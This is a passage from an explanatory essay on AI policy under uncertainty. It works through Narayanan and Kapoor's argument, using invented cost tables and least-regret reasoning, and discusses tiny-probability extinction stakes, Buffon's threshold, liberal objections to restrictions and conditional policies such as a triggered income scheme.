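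A sceptic might spend nearly all of a research budget on how task automation by itself can affect jobs, persuasion and other parts of society. An agnostic would spend more of it on finding out whether AI systems can learn unfamiliar work and retain what they learn, and on getting independent researchers access to company data. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. They suggest funding joint studies by researchers who disagree and collecting better records of how people misuse AI.

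### Invented costs and tiny probabilities

One can object that the invented costs determine the answer. If preparing for both cost 30 without AGI instead of 14, the threshold would rise from 7.4% to about 29%. It would rise by the same amount if preparing reduced the cost of AGI only from 100 to 90. If preparing reduced it from 500 to 50, the threshold would fall below 1%, and even the sceptic with a credence of 0.02 should prepare for both. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that we often don't know whether a policy would help or do harm. If preparing for AGI made things worse whether or not AGI arrived, no credence could justify it.

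This is a good reason not to take any recommendation from the table. But people who won't write down costs still have to choose a policy, and their choice will depend on unstated costs. The example at least shows what the sceptic and the agnostic would have to argue about. They might agree about the cost of an income scheme and disagree only about AGI, or the other way round.

A harder problem arises when the stakes are vast. Suppose that the harm from AGI without preparation were 10 billion instead of 100, perhaps because it might lead to human extinction, and that preparation would halve this. The probability of AGI above which preparation is worthwhile would fall to less than one in a billion. Preparation would then be worthwhile however sceptical someone was about AGI, and the evidence about AGI would hardly matter. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people consider extinction unimaginably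 bad because it would prevent all future lives, and that calculations with infinite values tend to produce absurd results.

Reasoning like this can justify almost anything, because with no evidence for the numbers, the conclusion depends on who imagines the largest stakes. Someone else could claim a one-in-a-billion chance that the same money, spent on medicine, would save humanity from a plague. A third person could claim that delaying AGI would prevent it from saving humanity.

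One traditional remedy is to ignore probabilities below some minimum. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of fifty-six would die within a day, and such men didn't worry about it. But whether a risk falls below the minimum depends on how people divide it up. A danger with a chance of one in 20,000 each day is below Buffon's minimum every day, yet over a year it adds up to nearly 2%. Ignoring a small risk is also dangerous when the evidence for it is good. Most homeowners insure against fire, though the chance of one in any year is well under 1%.

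The agnostic's argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. In the original example, the stakes for AGI are only ten times those for the alternative, and her lowest credence is one in twenty. She can check this by dividing all her credences by a thousand. Her range would then be 0.00005 to 0.0006, and she would prepare only for task automation. If an argument for a policy would still reach the same conclusion after that change, it rests on the size of the stakes, and its proponent shouldn't cite recent AI progress as support.

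Uncertainty doesn't by itself justify any particular programme. "Preparing for both" could mean retraining workers, taxing the owners of machines, licensing AI companies or stopping their research. Each of these needs its own evidence that it would work, and the least-regret rule can't replace that evidence. The rule can even favour an extravagant option. Suppose the government has a third option that costs 40 without AGI and only 15 with it. The largest regrets are now 85 for preparing only for task automation, 35 for preparing for both, and 30 for the new option. The rule therefore favours the new option, even though that option costs four times as much as the cheapest one if AGI never comes, and has the lowest expected cost only at credences in AGI above about 43%.

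Policies that restrict people's freedom need an additional justification. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think many opponents of California's vetoed bill objected to it for this reason. But the companies that build AI also act on a controversial belief, that their systems will be safe, and other people will share the harm if they are wrong. The principle is a stronger objection to a ban on research than to a duty to report accidents, which restricts companies very little and would be useful even if AGI is never built.

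A government can sometimes avoid choosing between attitudes by making a policy conditional. It could design an income scheme now but start paying only if wages fell by a stated amount across most occupations. A sceptic could support the scheme because she would expect it never to pay out. Conditional policies don't work for harms that happen too fast for anyone to respond, so people would still have to argue about how likely those harms are.
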